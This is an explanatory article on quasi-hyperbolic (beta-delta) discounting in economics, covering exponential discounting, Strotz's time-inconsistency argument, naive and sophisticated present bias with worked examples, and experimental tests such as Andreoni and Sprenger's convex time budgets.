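# Quasi-hyperbolic (beta-delta) discounting and the tests of its time inconsistency

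## Exponential discounting and the choice reversals it does not allow

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or the beta-delta model, is an economic model of how people weigh outcomes that arrive at different times. In any discounting model, an outcome usually counts for less the longer a person must wait for it. The beta-delta model applies an extra reduction, the factor beta, to every outcome that is not immediate, so a person is more impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow than between two consecutive days next month. Economists use it to explain why people abandon plans, as when someone resolves to start saving next month but spends the money when the month comes. Researchers have tested the model with choices over money, unpleasant work, food and commitment contracts, and with records of everyday spending. It modifies the older exponential discounting model, and most of the tests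 concern choices that an exponential discounter would never make.

### Samuelson's formula

Economists describe how good an outcome is for a person, at the moment it happens, by a number they call its utility, written u. Suppose a person expects the outcome c₀ today, c₁ one period from now, c₂ two periods from now, and so on. An exponential discounter values the whole stream today at

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + δ³u(c₃) + …

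The discount factor δ (delta) is usually a little below 1, and each period of waiting multiplies the weight on a utility by δ. With δ at 0.95 per year, a utility of 100 counts for 95 if it is a year away and 90.25 if it is two years away. Many authors instead quote a discount rate ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a δ of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3 per cent a year.

The formula comes from a short 1937 article by the American economist Paul Samuelson. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson wanted to infer how intense a person's satisfactions were from how that person spread an income over time, so he needed a rule for comparing satisfactions at different dates. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity", and near the end of the article he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a sum of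 satisfactions discounted in this way. Economists adopted the formula anyway, although nobody had shown that people choose this way. In their review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

Suppose a person who discounts exponentially, with a δ of 0.95 per week, must choose between a reward worth 100 units of utility and a larger one, available a week later, worth 110. If the smaller reward is available now, the person waits, because the larger one has a present value of 110 × 0.95 = 104.5. If both rewards are delayed by four weeks, the smaller is worth 100 × 0.95⁴, or 81.5, and the larger 110 × 0.95⁵, or 85.1, so the person still chooses the larger. Someone less patient, with a δ of 0.90, chooses the smaller reward both without the delay (100 against 99)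 and with it (65.6 against 65.0).

The four extra weeks reduce both values by the same proportion, so they don't affect which is larger. The choice depends only on whether 110δ exceeds 100, which it does when δ is above about 0.909. An exponential discounter may therefore be extremely impatient, but is equally impatient about this pair of rewards whether they are near or far off. Cheung (2024) concludes in *Time Preference* that differences in δ between people predict who makes more short-sighted choices in general, but give no specific reason to expect anyone to succumb to temptation.

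### Static and dynamic reversals

Frederick and colleagues give an example of a person whose choices do not fit exponential discounting. The person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow but, on the same day, prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. This is a static reversal, in which two choices made on the same day imply different impatience for near and far dates. If the money is worth as much to the person on one date as on another, no value of δ fits both choices.

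A dynamic reversal takes longer to observe. A researcher asks someone in May to choose between $100 on 1 June and $110 on 2 June, then offers the same choice again on 1 June. A dynamic reversal occurs if the person chooses the $110 in May but the $100 on 1 June. Preferences are time consistent if the ranking of dated outcomes stays the same regardless of the day on which the person evaluates them. A time-consistent person who learns nothing new therefore still wants to follow their earlier plan.

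Researchers often collect only the same-day pair of choices. They then assume, as Cheung explains, that a person who is patient about the far pair will turn impatient once its dates arrive. This assumption can be wrong. Someone with rent due this week might take $100 now over $110 next week, but say today that they would rather have $110 in five weeks than $100 in four. If they have no bill to pay four weeks later, they might wait for the $110 as planned. Their original answers would then contain a static reversal, but no dynamic reversal would follow. A dynamic reversal can also occur without a static one. Frederick and colleagues describe a person who discounts at one constant rate today and at a different constant rate in the next period. This person discounts exponentially on each day but can still overturn yesterday's decision. Researchers can safely infer dynamic reversals from static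 ones only under time invariance, which means that preferences depend on the delay from the day of asking and not on the calendar date.

### Strotz's question

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, introduced into economics the question of whether people keep to their plans. He imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over a period of time and chooses the plan that looks best today. He concluded that this person, if free to reconsider later, would generally not follow the plan, even if their wants and means turned out exactly as expected.

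Strotz's argument depends on why a person gives a future date a particular weight. Drinking champagne on 26 September may matter to someone because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is their birthday. A weight based on the birthday is the same in July as in August, but the distance shrinks every day. He asked what happens when distance affects the weight.

Write D(t) for the weight on utility that is t periods away, with D(0) = 1. In 1956 (the years are his) a person decides how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. Those years are one and two periods off, so the split depends on the ratio D(2)/D(1). When 1957 arrives, 1957 is the present and 1958 is one period away, and the split now depends on D(1)/D(0). If the two ratios differ, the person wants a different division from the one chosen in 1956, and the plan fails. Consistency therefore requires

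D(2)/D(1) = D(1)/D(0).

The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring years seen from every earlier year, so the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) must be the same number, δ, for all t. Since D(0) = 1, it follows that D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ², and in general D(t) = δᵗ, which is Samuelson's formula.

Conversely, if the weights are δᵗ, the passing of s periods divides the weight on every remaining date by δˢ, and scaling all the weights by one number does not change the best plan. As Fievet points out, Samuelson noticed this in 1937, when he remarked that a person who decided afresh at every instant would spend exactly as they had decided at the start. Strotz added that no other weights that depend only on delay have this property.

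Strotz doubted that anyone discounts exponentially by nature. He thought most people begin life over-valuing satisfactions that are close, then learn a steadier rule from parents and social pressure, though they sometimes lapse. A person who does not see the problem keeps remaking plans and becomes what he called a spendthrift. Someone who does see it can try to bind their future conduct, or can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out. He noted that he took his own salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have had it in nine and used the interest. He made no measurements, and his other evidence was also drawn from everyday life, including resolutions to save that start next month, cigarettes given up after the weekend, and cars sold on instalments with nothing due for two months.

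### Pigeons, a survey and the hyperbola

Some of the first measurements came from laboratory animals. In an experiment the psychiatrist George Ainslie reported in 1974, pigeons could peck a key whose only effect was to stop them from pecking a later key for an immediate but inferior grain reward. Ainslie recalls in *Annotated Bibliography* that only a minority of the birds learned to use the first key, but those that did used it reliably. The key is useful only to an animal that would otherwise change its choice a few moments later.

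Ainslie then looked for preference reversals with the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two lit keys. A peck on the green key brought 2 seconds of access to food after a delay of D seconds. A peck on the white key brought 4 seconds of access after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted a minute whatever the bird did, so choosing the earlier food did not bring the next meal sooner. Over 320 sessions and eleven months, the experimenters varied D between 0.01 and 12 seconds and kept the four-second gap fixed.

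All six birds chose the small, almost immediate meal when D was 0.01 seconds. As D increased, each bird switched to the larger meal at some point between 0.01 and 8 seconds. An exponential discounter would have chosen the same key throughout. When the experimenters returned D to 0.01 seconds, four birds switched back to the small meal, but the other two kept choosing the large one on every trial. Something besides the current delays, perhaps habit, must have influenced those two.

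The best-known figures for humans come from a survey that the economist Richard Thaler published in 1981. He asked people how much money they would have to receive after a month, a year or ten years to value it the same as $15 now. Frederick and colleagues convert the median answers into continuously compounded annual discount rates, both over the whole wait from today and over only the time that each longer wait adds to the previous one.

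| Wait | Median sum required | Annual rate over the whole wait | Annual rate over the added stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 345% |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 100% (month 1 to month 12) |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 7.7% (year 1 to year 10) |

The median respondent asked for $50 after a year, but an exponential discounter who wanted $20 after a month would want about $474, since the sum has to grow by a third every month.

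Psychologists summarised findings like these with a hyperbola,

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

in which k measures how steeply a person discounts. Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed this form in the 1980s, and in the curve-fitting studies that Frederick and colleagues review, hyperbolic functions fitted people's answers better than exponential ones did. The ratio of successive weights is no longer constant. With k at 0.2 per week, the first week of waiting multiplies the value of a reward by 0.83, while the eleventh multiplies it by 0.94.

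For the rewards worth 100 and 110, this means that if the smaller is available now, the larger is worth 110/1.2, about 92, and the person takes the smaller. If the smaller is five weeks away and the larger six, both are worth exactly 50. With longer delays, the person prefers the larger reward. At ten and eleven weeks, for example, the values are 33.3 and 34.4. If k stays the same as the weeks pass, a person who plans ten weeks ahead to wait for the larger reward will change their mind during the last five weeks before the smaller one is available.

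Thaler's survey could not show whether people do change their minds in this way, because he did not ask the same people again a month or a year later. His figures also do not isolate the effect of remoteness. All his intervals began today, so the longest wait was also the longest interval, and people may simply discount less per month when they consider a long interval as a whole. Daniel Read tested this in 2001 by asking about a 24-month interval and, separately, about the three eight-month intervals that make it up. The rates for the three parts were about equal, with no sign of declining impatience, but compounded together they came to more discounting than people applied to the full 24 months. Discount rates also vary with the size of the sum. Thaler's respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which imply rates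 of 139 and 29 per cent.

The other human experiments of the period came closer, because they held the gap between the two rewards fixed and moved both dates. Ainslie and Varda Haendel reported in 1983 that people preferred smaller, earlier sums only when these were near, whether or not real money was at stake. But all the reversal studies that Frederick and colleagues cite, of both people and pigeons, were of the static kind. Frederick and colleagues remark that researchers seemed to assume that a person who preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days would choose the $100 if brought back to the laboratory after 30 days. In the 1981 pigeon experiment, a single peck settled each trial, so no bird could reverse its choice. The 1974 commitment key is better evidence of a conflict between earlier and later preferences, though it comes from a few birds and delays of seconds.

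In the same review, Frederick and colleagues plotted the average discount factor from each published study against that study's time horizon. The factor rose with the horizon, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but once they left out the studies with horizons of a year or less, the correlation was almost exactly zero (−0.0026). The comparison is rough because the studies differed in much else besides horizon, but it suggests that the extra impatience is concentrated near the present. At longer delays there is little sign of a further decline in the discount rate, and a constant rate would describe the averages about as well as a hyperbola.

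## How the beta-delta model works and why economists adopted it

In the beta-delta model, a person in period t values a stream of consumption at

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β Σₖ δᵏ u(cₜ₊ₖ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here cₜ is consumption now and cₜ₊ₖ is consumption k periods later, while u and δ have the same meaning as in Samuelson's formula. Σ adds up the terms for every future period, and β multiplies the whole sum, so the weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. If β is 1, the formula is Samuelson's. A β below 1 is called present bias, and a β above 1 future bias.

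Strotz showed that a person keeps to their plans only if the ratio between the discount weights on neighbouring periods is constant. In the beta-delta model, this ratio is βδ between the present and the next period and δ between all later neighbouring periods, so his condition fails only at the first step.

Suppose β is 0.8, δ is 1 and a period is a day. A person can have a reward worth 100 units of utility now or one worth 110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's reward counts for 0.8 × 110 = 88, so they take the 100. If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, β applies to both. They are worth 80 and 88, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 30 the smaller reward is immediate, the values are again 100 and 88, and the person takes the smaller reward instead of waiting as planned.

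The person changes their mind only on day 30. On day 29 the values are still 80 and 88. Someone with the hyperbolic weights described earlier can change their mind weeks ahead. With these parameters, the person abandons a plan to wait only when the later reward is worth between 100 and 125. If it were worth 130, it would count for 104 even on day 30, and the person would wait as planned.

### From generations to individual savers

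Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced these weights in 1968 to study how much a nation saves. Each period in their model was a generation. They called the case of β = 1 "perfect altruism" and the case of β below 1 "imperfect altruism" (Lau, 2001, *On the Euler Equations of Hyperbolic-Discounting Growth Models*). An imperfectly altruistic generation favors itself over its children more than it favors its children over its grandchildren. It therefore wants its children to save more than they will choose to.

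David Laibson applied the formula to a single person's choices in his 1994 doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin date economists' serious interest in the subject from that work. George Akerlof had already used what amounts to the special case δ = 1 in a 1991 lecture on procrastination, though he described it as a tendency to give today's costs too much weight. Laibson introduced the name "quasi-hyperbolic" in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997).

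That article models saving by a consumer who has a liquid account, which they can spend from at once, and an illiquid one, which releases money one period after they request it. Knowing that they will be tempted to overspend next period, the consumer keeps most of their wealth in the illiquid account. They then spend all their available cash each period, so their spending rises and falls with their income. In one example, with β at 0.6 and assets of about three times income, spending rose by about 0.4 per cent when income rose by a predictable 1 per cent. An exponential discounter with that much wealth would have kept their spending smooth despite the change in income.

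β has no direct effect on how much money this consumer moves out of the illiquid account. The money cannot arrive before the next period, so the decision compares only future dates, and β cancels out.

Laibson pointed out that more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion of domestic assets held by American households in 1994 was illiquid, mostly in pensions, life insurance, houses and land. This is weak evidence that people want to restrain themselves. As O'Donoghue and Rabin noted in 2015, illiquid assets usually pay a higher return, so someone who foresaw no temptation might also choose them.

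In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin applied the model to the timing of a single task rather than to saving. They introduced the term "present-biased preferences" and worked out how people who foresee their bias behave differently from those who do not.

### The case for two parameters

The beta-delta model accounts for the reversals that the exponential model rules out by adding one parameter, β. Exponential discounting is the case β = 1, so a researcher can estimate β from a person's choices and check whether it differs from 1. The model keeps the other assumptions of exponential discounting, including some doubtful ones. For example, it shares a restriction that Frederick and colleagues note in the standard model: a person's choice between Italian and Thai food tonight cannot depend on what they ate last night.

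Another argument for the model is that β allows a person to be noticeably impatient today without neglecting the distant future. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin consider someone who cares 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow. If this person discounted exponentially, they would give utility a year away a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and so would care about 40 times as much about now as about next year. Even a daily difference of 0.1 per cent implies a yearly factor of 0.69, which would also have to apply between the seventh and eighth years from now. By contrast, with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the values Laibson used to draw his discount curve, the discount rate is about 52 per cent for the first period and 1 per cent for each later one.

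A hyperbolic discount function also has high short-run and low long-run discount rates, but O'Donoghue and Rabin say that economists preferred beta-delta largely because it was easier to work with. Its weights are exponential from the next period onwards, so most of the existing mathematics still applies. O'Donoghue and Rabin have since come to think that beta-delta also describes the psychology better, but they acknowledge that few studies have compared the two forms directly.

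When a person in the model anticipates their own future lapses, a small change in wealth can make their spending jump, and the usual calculus methods then fail. Laibson avoided this problem by limiting how much income could vary. In his example, where β was two-thirds, the highest income could be at most one and a half times the lowest.

### Naive and sophisticated selves

The formula describes what a person wants in each period. To predict what they will do, an economist must also know what the person expects to want later. Economists usually treat the person as a sequence of selves, one for each period. Each self controls only its own period's choice and makes it taking into account what it expects later selves to do.

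Perceived beta, written β̂ (beta-hat), is the β that a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person knows their future bias exactly, so β̂ = β. A naive person expects to have no bias from the next period on, so β̂ = 1, and is surprised each time. Strotz and Pollak had both described these two extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, added partial naivety, with β̂ between β and 1. A partially naive person knows that they will be tempted but underestimates how strongly.

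In the example of 100 against 110, with β = 0.8, someone with a β̂ of 0.95 expects to value the later reward at 104.5 on day 30. They expect to wait, but they will take the 100. Someone with a β̂ of 0.85 expects to value the later reward at 93.5. They correctly predict that they will take the 100, although they too underestimate their bias. Correctly predicting one choice therefore does not show that a person is sophisticated.

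### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference with a person who goes to the cinema every Saturday. The films on the next four Saturdays are mediocre, good, great and outstanding, and seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person must miss one of them to write a report for work. Whichever Saturday they write it, the report brings the same benefit later, so only the value of the missed film matters. There is no ordinary discounting (δ = 1), and present-biased people have a β of 1/2.

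A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday, when it costs only 3.

A naive person compares a cost of 3 now with a cost of 5 next week, which counts for 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. On the second Saturday the choice is between a cost of 5 now and 8 a week later, which counts for 4, so they put it off again. On the third it is between 8 now and 13 a week later, which counts for 6.5, so they put it off once more. On the fourth Saturday they have to write the report and miss the best film.

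A sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know that on the third Saturday they would put the report off, since 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the last film, at a discounted cost of 6.5, so they would write the report that day instead, at a cost of 5. On the first Saturday they foresee this, so they expect waiting to cost them 5 a week later, which they discount to 2.5. That is less than the cost of 3 for writing the report immediately, so they see the mediocre film and write the report on the second Saturday.

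The results change if the films are rewards. Suppose the person has a coupon for one free film and cannot afford any others. A time-consistent person waits for the last film. A naive person skips the first two, worth 3 and 5, because the last film counts for 6.5. But on the third Saturday they use the coupon, because that film is worth 8 immediately.

The sophisticated person foresees that choice. On the second Saturday, waiting would mean seeing the third film, which counts for only 4, so they would see the second film, worth 5. On the first Saturday, waiting therefore means seeing the second film, which counts for only 2.5, so they see the first film, worth 3, even though it is the worst.

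| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report | First Saturday | Fourth | Second |
| Uses the coupon | Fourth Saturday | Third | First |

In both versions the sophisticated person acts before the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task is to be done only once, the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one. Expecting to misbehave later makes waiting less attractive, which helps when the temptation is to delay and harms when the temptation is to act too soon.

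Present bias can cause large harm even if β is very close to 1. A naive person can put off an unpleasant task many times, losing a little each time, because they always believe the current delay is the last. A sophisticated person with an enjoyable task can lose as much, because expecting to give in later makes them more likely to give in now. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure these losses by the person's preferences from a distance, with β set to 1, and acknowledge that this favors the long-run self.

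Sophistication can also hide present bias. In another of their examples, someone with a β of 1/2 must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The finished paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sports broadcasts they would miss are worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. The sophisticated person sees that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. An observer who saw only that they wrote it early would not suspect present bias.

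An extra option can also lead naive people to do nothing, as O'Donoghue and Rabin show in *Choice and Procrastination*. Suppose β is 0.9, δ is almost 1, and a person can do only one of two tasks. The small task takes 5 units of effort once and brings 1 unit of benefit every day afterwards, while the large one takes 20 and brings 2 a day. Postponing a task by a day makes its effort count for a tenth less but forfeits one day's benefit, which is also discounted by a tenth. For the small task this saves 0.5 and loses 0.9, so a naive person who has only that task does it immediately. For the large task it saves 2 and loses 1.8. If both are available, the naive person plans to do the large one tomorrow, because it is much better in the long run, but makes the same plan every day and never does either. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that an employee might similarly join a pension plan with one fund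 at once but keep putting off joining a plan with several.

### Saving with foresight

Economists study saving with a condition called an Euler equation, which holds when a person cannot gain by moving a little spending from one period to the next. For an exponential discounter it is

u′(cₜ) = Rδ u′(cₜ₊₁).

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from spending one more unit of money, and R is what a unit saved now will be worth next period, including interest. If the left side were smaller than the right, the person would be better off saving more.

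Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, derived the corresponding condition for a sophisticated beta-delta consumer with uncertain income and a limit on borrowing. Without the uncertainty, and when the borrowing limit does not bind, it is

u′(cₜ) = R[mβδ + (1 − m)δ] u′(cₜ₊₁),

where m is the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra unit of money that the person will spend next period. The discount factor δ has become a weighted average of βδ and δ.

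The reason is that today's self cannot decide what happens to the money it saves. Next period's self will spend a share m of it, and today's self values each unit of that spending at βδu′(cₜ₊₁). Next period's self will save the rest. At the margin, that self is indifferent between spending a unit and saving it, after multiplying the value of everything the saving will bring by β. Today's self does not apply β between two future periods, so it values a saved unit 1/β times as much as a spent one, at βδu′(cₜ₊₁) × 1/β = δu′(cₜ₊₁).

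The consumer's apparent patience thus depends on their circumstances. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.95, someone who will spend every extra unit next period has an effective discount factor of 0.76, equivalent to a discount rate of 32 per cent. Someone who will spend a twentieth of each extra unit has a factor of 0.94 and a rate of about 6 per cent. In Harris and Laibson's example, the rate varies between 5 and 41 per cent. People who live from payday to payday usually spend most of any extra money, so they can appear much less patient than wealthier people with the same β and δ.

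Lau derived a similar equation for a growing economy and concluded that the weighted average did not apply to it. The difference arises because Lau measures the propensity to consume per unit of capital, not per unit of money available to spend. If both equations use the second measure, they have the same form.

### What the axioms require

Economists have also identified conditions on people's choices, called axioms, that are equivalent to a discounting formula. Tjalling Koopmans did this for exponential discounting in 1960. One of his main axioms was stationarity, which means that a person's ranking of two dated outcomes does not change if both are delayed by the same amount of time. Takashi Hayashi, in 2003, and José Luis Montiel Olea and Tomasz Strzalecki, in 2014, gave corresponding axioms for the beta-delta model.

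Their central axiom, quasi-stationarity, is a weaker version of stationarity that applies only when both outcomes are in the future. Under this axiom, someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days must also prefer $110 in two days to $100 tomorrow, other things being equal, but may still prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discounter can violate this axiom.

Quasi-stationarity alone would allow a person to use one utility scale for today and a different one for later. For example, they might value cake twice as much as fruit when eating today, but value the two equally when planning ahead. A single β cannot produce this pattern, because it reduces the future value of cake and fruit in the same proportion. A further axiom therefore requires the two scales to differ only by a common factor. Hayashi compared the scales through choices between lotteries. Montiel Olea and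 Strzalecki compared them without risk, using payments spread over several later dates whose combined weight matches the weight on an earlier date. Present bias also requires that bringing the earlier of two outcomes into the present never makes it less attractive relative to the later one.

These axioms concern choices that a person makes on a single day, so they do not determine β̂. *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* (Ahn, Iijima and Sarver, 2020) adds an axiom for naivety. It also changes the model so that resisting temptation is possible but lowers utility, because the usual version, in which the person gives in, causes technical difficulties over an infinite horizon.

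### How long is now?

The formula divides time into periods but does not specify how long a period lasts. This matters much more here than in the exponential model, where a researcher can convert a daily δ into a weekly one by raising it to the seventh power. β has no such conversion. With β = 0.8, δ = 1 and a period of one day, a person chooses 100 today over 110 tomorrow. If the period is a week and both days fall within it, β applies to neither reward, and the same person waits for the 110.

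O'Donoghue and Rabin warned in 2015 that the choice of period can also distort estimates. Monthly spending may result from thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias. An economist who treats the month as a single decision will make the person seem extremely impatient, and will then mispredict how that person would choose between something now and something a month away.

Harris and Laibson's *Instantaneous Gratification* develops a continuous-time version of the model in which the present can shrink to an instant. This version removes the erratic spending that foresight can cause in the period-by-period model. An earlier draft of the paper lists two other remedies. Economists can restrict the parameters, since the problem arises mainly when people are not very averse to risk, or assume complete naivety, although even partial awareness brings the problem back. None of this establishes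 how long the present lasts for an actual person, so an experimenter who pays "today", at the end of a session or by evening, has to assume that this still counts as now.

Han Bleichrodt, Rogier Potter van Loon and Drazen Prelec addressed a different difficulty, the meaning of β itself, in *Beta-Delta or Delta-Tau?* (2022). They replaced β with a length of time, τ (tau). The weight on an outcome t periods away is

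D(t) = δᵗ⁺ᵗᵃᵘ for t above 0, and D(0) = 1,

where the exponent is the sum t + τ. The person treats everything in the future as τ periods further away than it is. The two versions describe the same preferences when β equals δ raised to the power τ.

τ is how much longer a person will wait for a larger reward once the smaller one is no longer immediate. Suppose someone is just willing to give up a small reward now for a larger one in ten days. If the small reward is a month away, they will accept a gap of 10 + τ days. With β = 0.9, τ is about 10 days for a person whose daily δ is 0.99 and about 105 days for one whose daily δ is 0.999. The second person is more patient, but their willingness to wait changes ten times as much. Comparing only β would suggest that the two are equally inconsistent.

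The reformulation requires some ordinary discounting. If δ is 1, as in the example of 100 against 110, ordinary discounting does not reduce a reward's value at any finite delay, so τ does not exist. The reformulation also keeps the jump between now and later, so a researcher still has to decide where the present ends.

The model also does not specify when a person feels the utility of an outcome. β applies to utility, and someone who receives cash today may not spend it for weeks. Researchers must therefore make an assumption about this timing before they treat a payment as an immediate reward.

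### The predictions that can be tested

A present-biased person should show static reversals, but only when the earlier of the two dates is now. If an experimenter delays both rewards just enough to take them out of the present, the choices should look exponential. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that impatience will still decline somewhat. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore argue that an experiment that finds no reversals between two future dates counts against hyperbolic discounting but not against beta-delta.

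Because the weights depend only on delay, preferences should reverse as the dates arrive, shifting towards earlier rewards and later costs. In an example from *Doing It Now or Later*, a person asked in February chooses seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but puts the work off when 1 April comes.

The direction of a reversal matters because people might change their minds for reasons other than present bias. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, study borrowers whose discount factor varies at random from one period to the next. These borrowers have time-consistent preferences, since they plan for each possible value and then follow the plan. If borrowers with correct expectations had to choose in advance, they would later want to change the choice, sometimes towards the present and sometimes away from it. If they overestimated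 how patient they would be, the changes would lean towards the present. In the extreme case, where they are certain of being patient and never are, they behave exactly like fully naive beta-delta borrowers. Reversals that lean towards the present are therefore consistent with present bias, but they could also occur because people overestimate their future patience.

The model also predicts that only people who foresee their bias will want a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises their later choices. In the example of 100 against 110, a sophisticated person would give up something a month ahead to make sure of the 110. A naive person, or a partially naive one whose β̂ is above 0.91, sees no need to. Someone who refuses a commitment device may therefore still have a β well below 1. Accepting one is not conclusive either. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a shopper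 who repeatedly buys small packets of snacks when a large one would be cheaper. The shopper may be trying to limit what they eat at home, or may wrongly expect each time not to want any more.

Naive people can reveal their inconsistency without such a device, by ending up with an outcome that is worse in every respect than one they passed over. O'Donoghue and Rabin construct a task that a person must do on one of three days, with an immediate cost and a later reward. The cost is 0 and the reward 1 on the first day, 5 and 8 on the second, and 1 and 0 on the third. If β is 1/2, a naive person skips the first day because the second looks better, with a discounted net gain of 1.5 against 0.5. On the second day, doing the task means an immediate cost of 5 for a reward discounted to 4, a net loss of 1, while waiting until the third day counts as a loss of 0.5. The person therefore waits, and on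 the third day bears a cost of 1 for no reward.

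## Dividing money between dates: convex time budgets

In the 2000s, economists usually looked for present bias with price lists. Each list is a column of choices between a smaller sum on one date and a larger sum on a later one, with the implied interest rate rising from row to row. The row where a person switches to the later payment shows roughly which two sums they value equally. A second list offers similar choices with both dates further off.

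Suppose someone values $16 today as highly as $20 in 35 days, and $18 in 35 days as highly as $20 in 70 days. If every dollar adds the same amount of utility, the first comparison implies that βδ³⁵ is 0.8 and the second that δ³⁵ is 0.9. Dividing 0.8 by 0.9 gives a β of about 0.89.

A person without present bias could give the same answers. The experimenter can hand over today's money in the room but can only promise later payments. Participants who doubt the promise, or who would have to make a special trip to collect the money, will want extra compensation for waiting. On the second list both payments are promises, so doubt and inconvenience apply to both. The extra impatience therefore appears only when the sooner payment is immediate, as it would if β were below 1.

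Assuming that every dollar adds the same utility causes a different error. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, $20 provides less than 25 per cent more utility than $16. If utility is the square root of the sum, the same answers imply a β of 0.94, and the discount over the first 35 days falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. In 2008 Steffen Andersen and three co-authors tried to correct for this by measuring the curvature of utility separately, from Danish participants' choices between lotteries. Their estimate of the annual discount rate fell from 25 per cent to 10 per cent.

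### From two options to a whole budget

Each row of a price list offers only a choice between a sooner payment and a later one. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) also let people combine the two, in a task they called a convex time budget. Participants divided 100 tokens between a sooner date, t days away, and a later date, k days after that. In one budget, a token was worth 16 cents on the sooner date and 20 cents on the later one, so a participant could take $16 sooner, $20 later, or a mixture in which each dollar given up on the sooner date added $1.25 to the later payment.

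Write 1 + r for this exchange rate, m for what all the tokens are worth on the later date, and cₜ and cₜ₊ₖ for the two payments. The budget line is

(1 + r)cₜ + cₜ₊ₖ = m.

Andreoni and Sprenger assumed that a payment of c gives a utility of cᵅ/α. If α is 1, utility is a straight line, and the lower α is, the more it curves. The best division is the one where moving another dollar between the dates brings no gain. On a graph, this is where the budget line just touches a curve joining equally attractive pairs of payments, so economists call it the tangency condition. In logarithms it is

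ln(cₜ/cₜ₊ₖ) = [ln β + k ln δ + ln(1 + r)]/(α − 1),

where the term ln β appears only if the sooner date is today.

Varying the interest rate and both dates lets the experimenter estimate the three parameters separately. The response to the interest rate, with the dates fixed, identifies α. Someone with nearly linear utility moves almost all their tokens when the rate changes a little, while someone with strongly curved utility prefers to keep the two payments similar. The effect of a longer gap between the dates identifies δ. The experimenter identifies β by comparing budgets whose sooner date is today with budgets whose sooner date is weeks away, holding the gap and the interest rate fixed.

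For example, when tokens are worth 16 cents sooner and 20 cents later, a person with α at 0.5 who discounts by 5 per cent over the gap chooses $7.52 sooner and $10.60 later if both dates are in the future. If the sooner date is today and β is 0.9, they choose $8.36 today and $9.55 later. With α at 0.92, the same β would raise the sooner payment from about $2.04 to $5.64. The task is therefore sensitive to present bias when utility is close to linear.

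The formula applies only to people who put some tokens on both dates. Many participants put all their tokens on one date, at a corner of the budget, and Andreoni and Sprenger allow for this statistically in some of their estimates. They also had to assume how much other money a participant was spending on each date. When they added the students' average daily spending of about $7 to every payment, one estimate of α fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but β barely changed.

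### Cheques in campus mailboxes

In January 2009, 97 first- and second-year students at the University of California, San Diego, each divided tokens between a sooner and a later payment in 45 budgets. The sooner date was the same day, a week away or five weeks away, and the later date was 35, 70 or 98 days after that. The annual interest rate ran from zero to about 1,300 per cent. Each student received the payments from one of their choices, drawn at random.

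Andreoni and Sprenger took unusual care to make the earlier and later payments equally convenient and certain. They recruited only students who lived on campus, and put every payment, including the same-day ones, in the students' locked mailboxes. Each student also received a $10 fee in two halves, one on each date, so choosing a single date for the rest of the money would not save a trip to the mailbox. The students addressed the envelopes and wrote the amounts owed inside the flaps. The payments were personal cheques from Andreoni, who gave out his business card and promised to deliver any missing payment by hand. In a survey, 97 per cent said they trusted that they would be paid.

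The students took no more money on the sooner date when that date was today than when it was in the future. Depending on the statistical method, estimates for the whole group ranged from 1.00 to 1.03 for β and from 25 to 38 per cent for the annual discount rate. The median β for individuals was 1.001, and nine in ten individual estimates fell between 0.91 and 1.11.

The same students filled in ordinary price lists, with the same payment arrangements. Of the 84 students with usable answers, 14 appeared present-biased, nine future-biased and 61 neither. Earlier studies using similar lists classified about a third of people as present-biased. This suggests that the careful payment arrangements, rather than the tokens, removed the effect. In a companion paper, *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) argue that uncontrolled payment risk can produce choices that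 look present-biased.

The students' choices between lotteries also cast doubt on the Danish correction. The curvature Andreoni and Sprenger calculated from these choices was almost uncorrelated (0.07) with the curvature they estimated from the token budgets.

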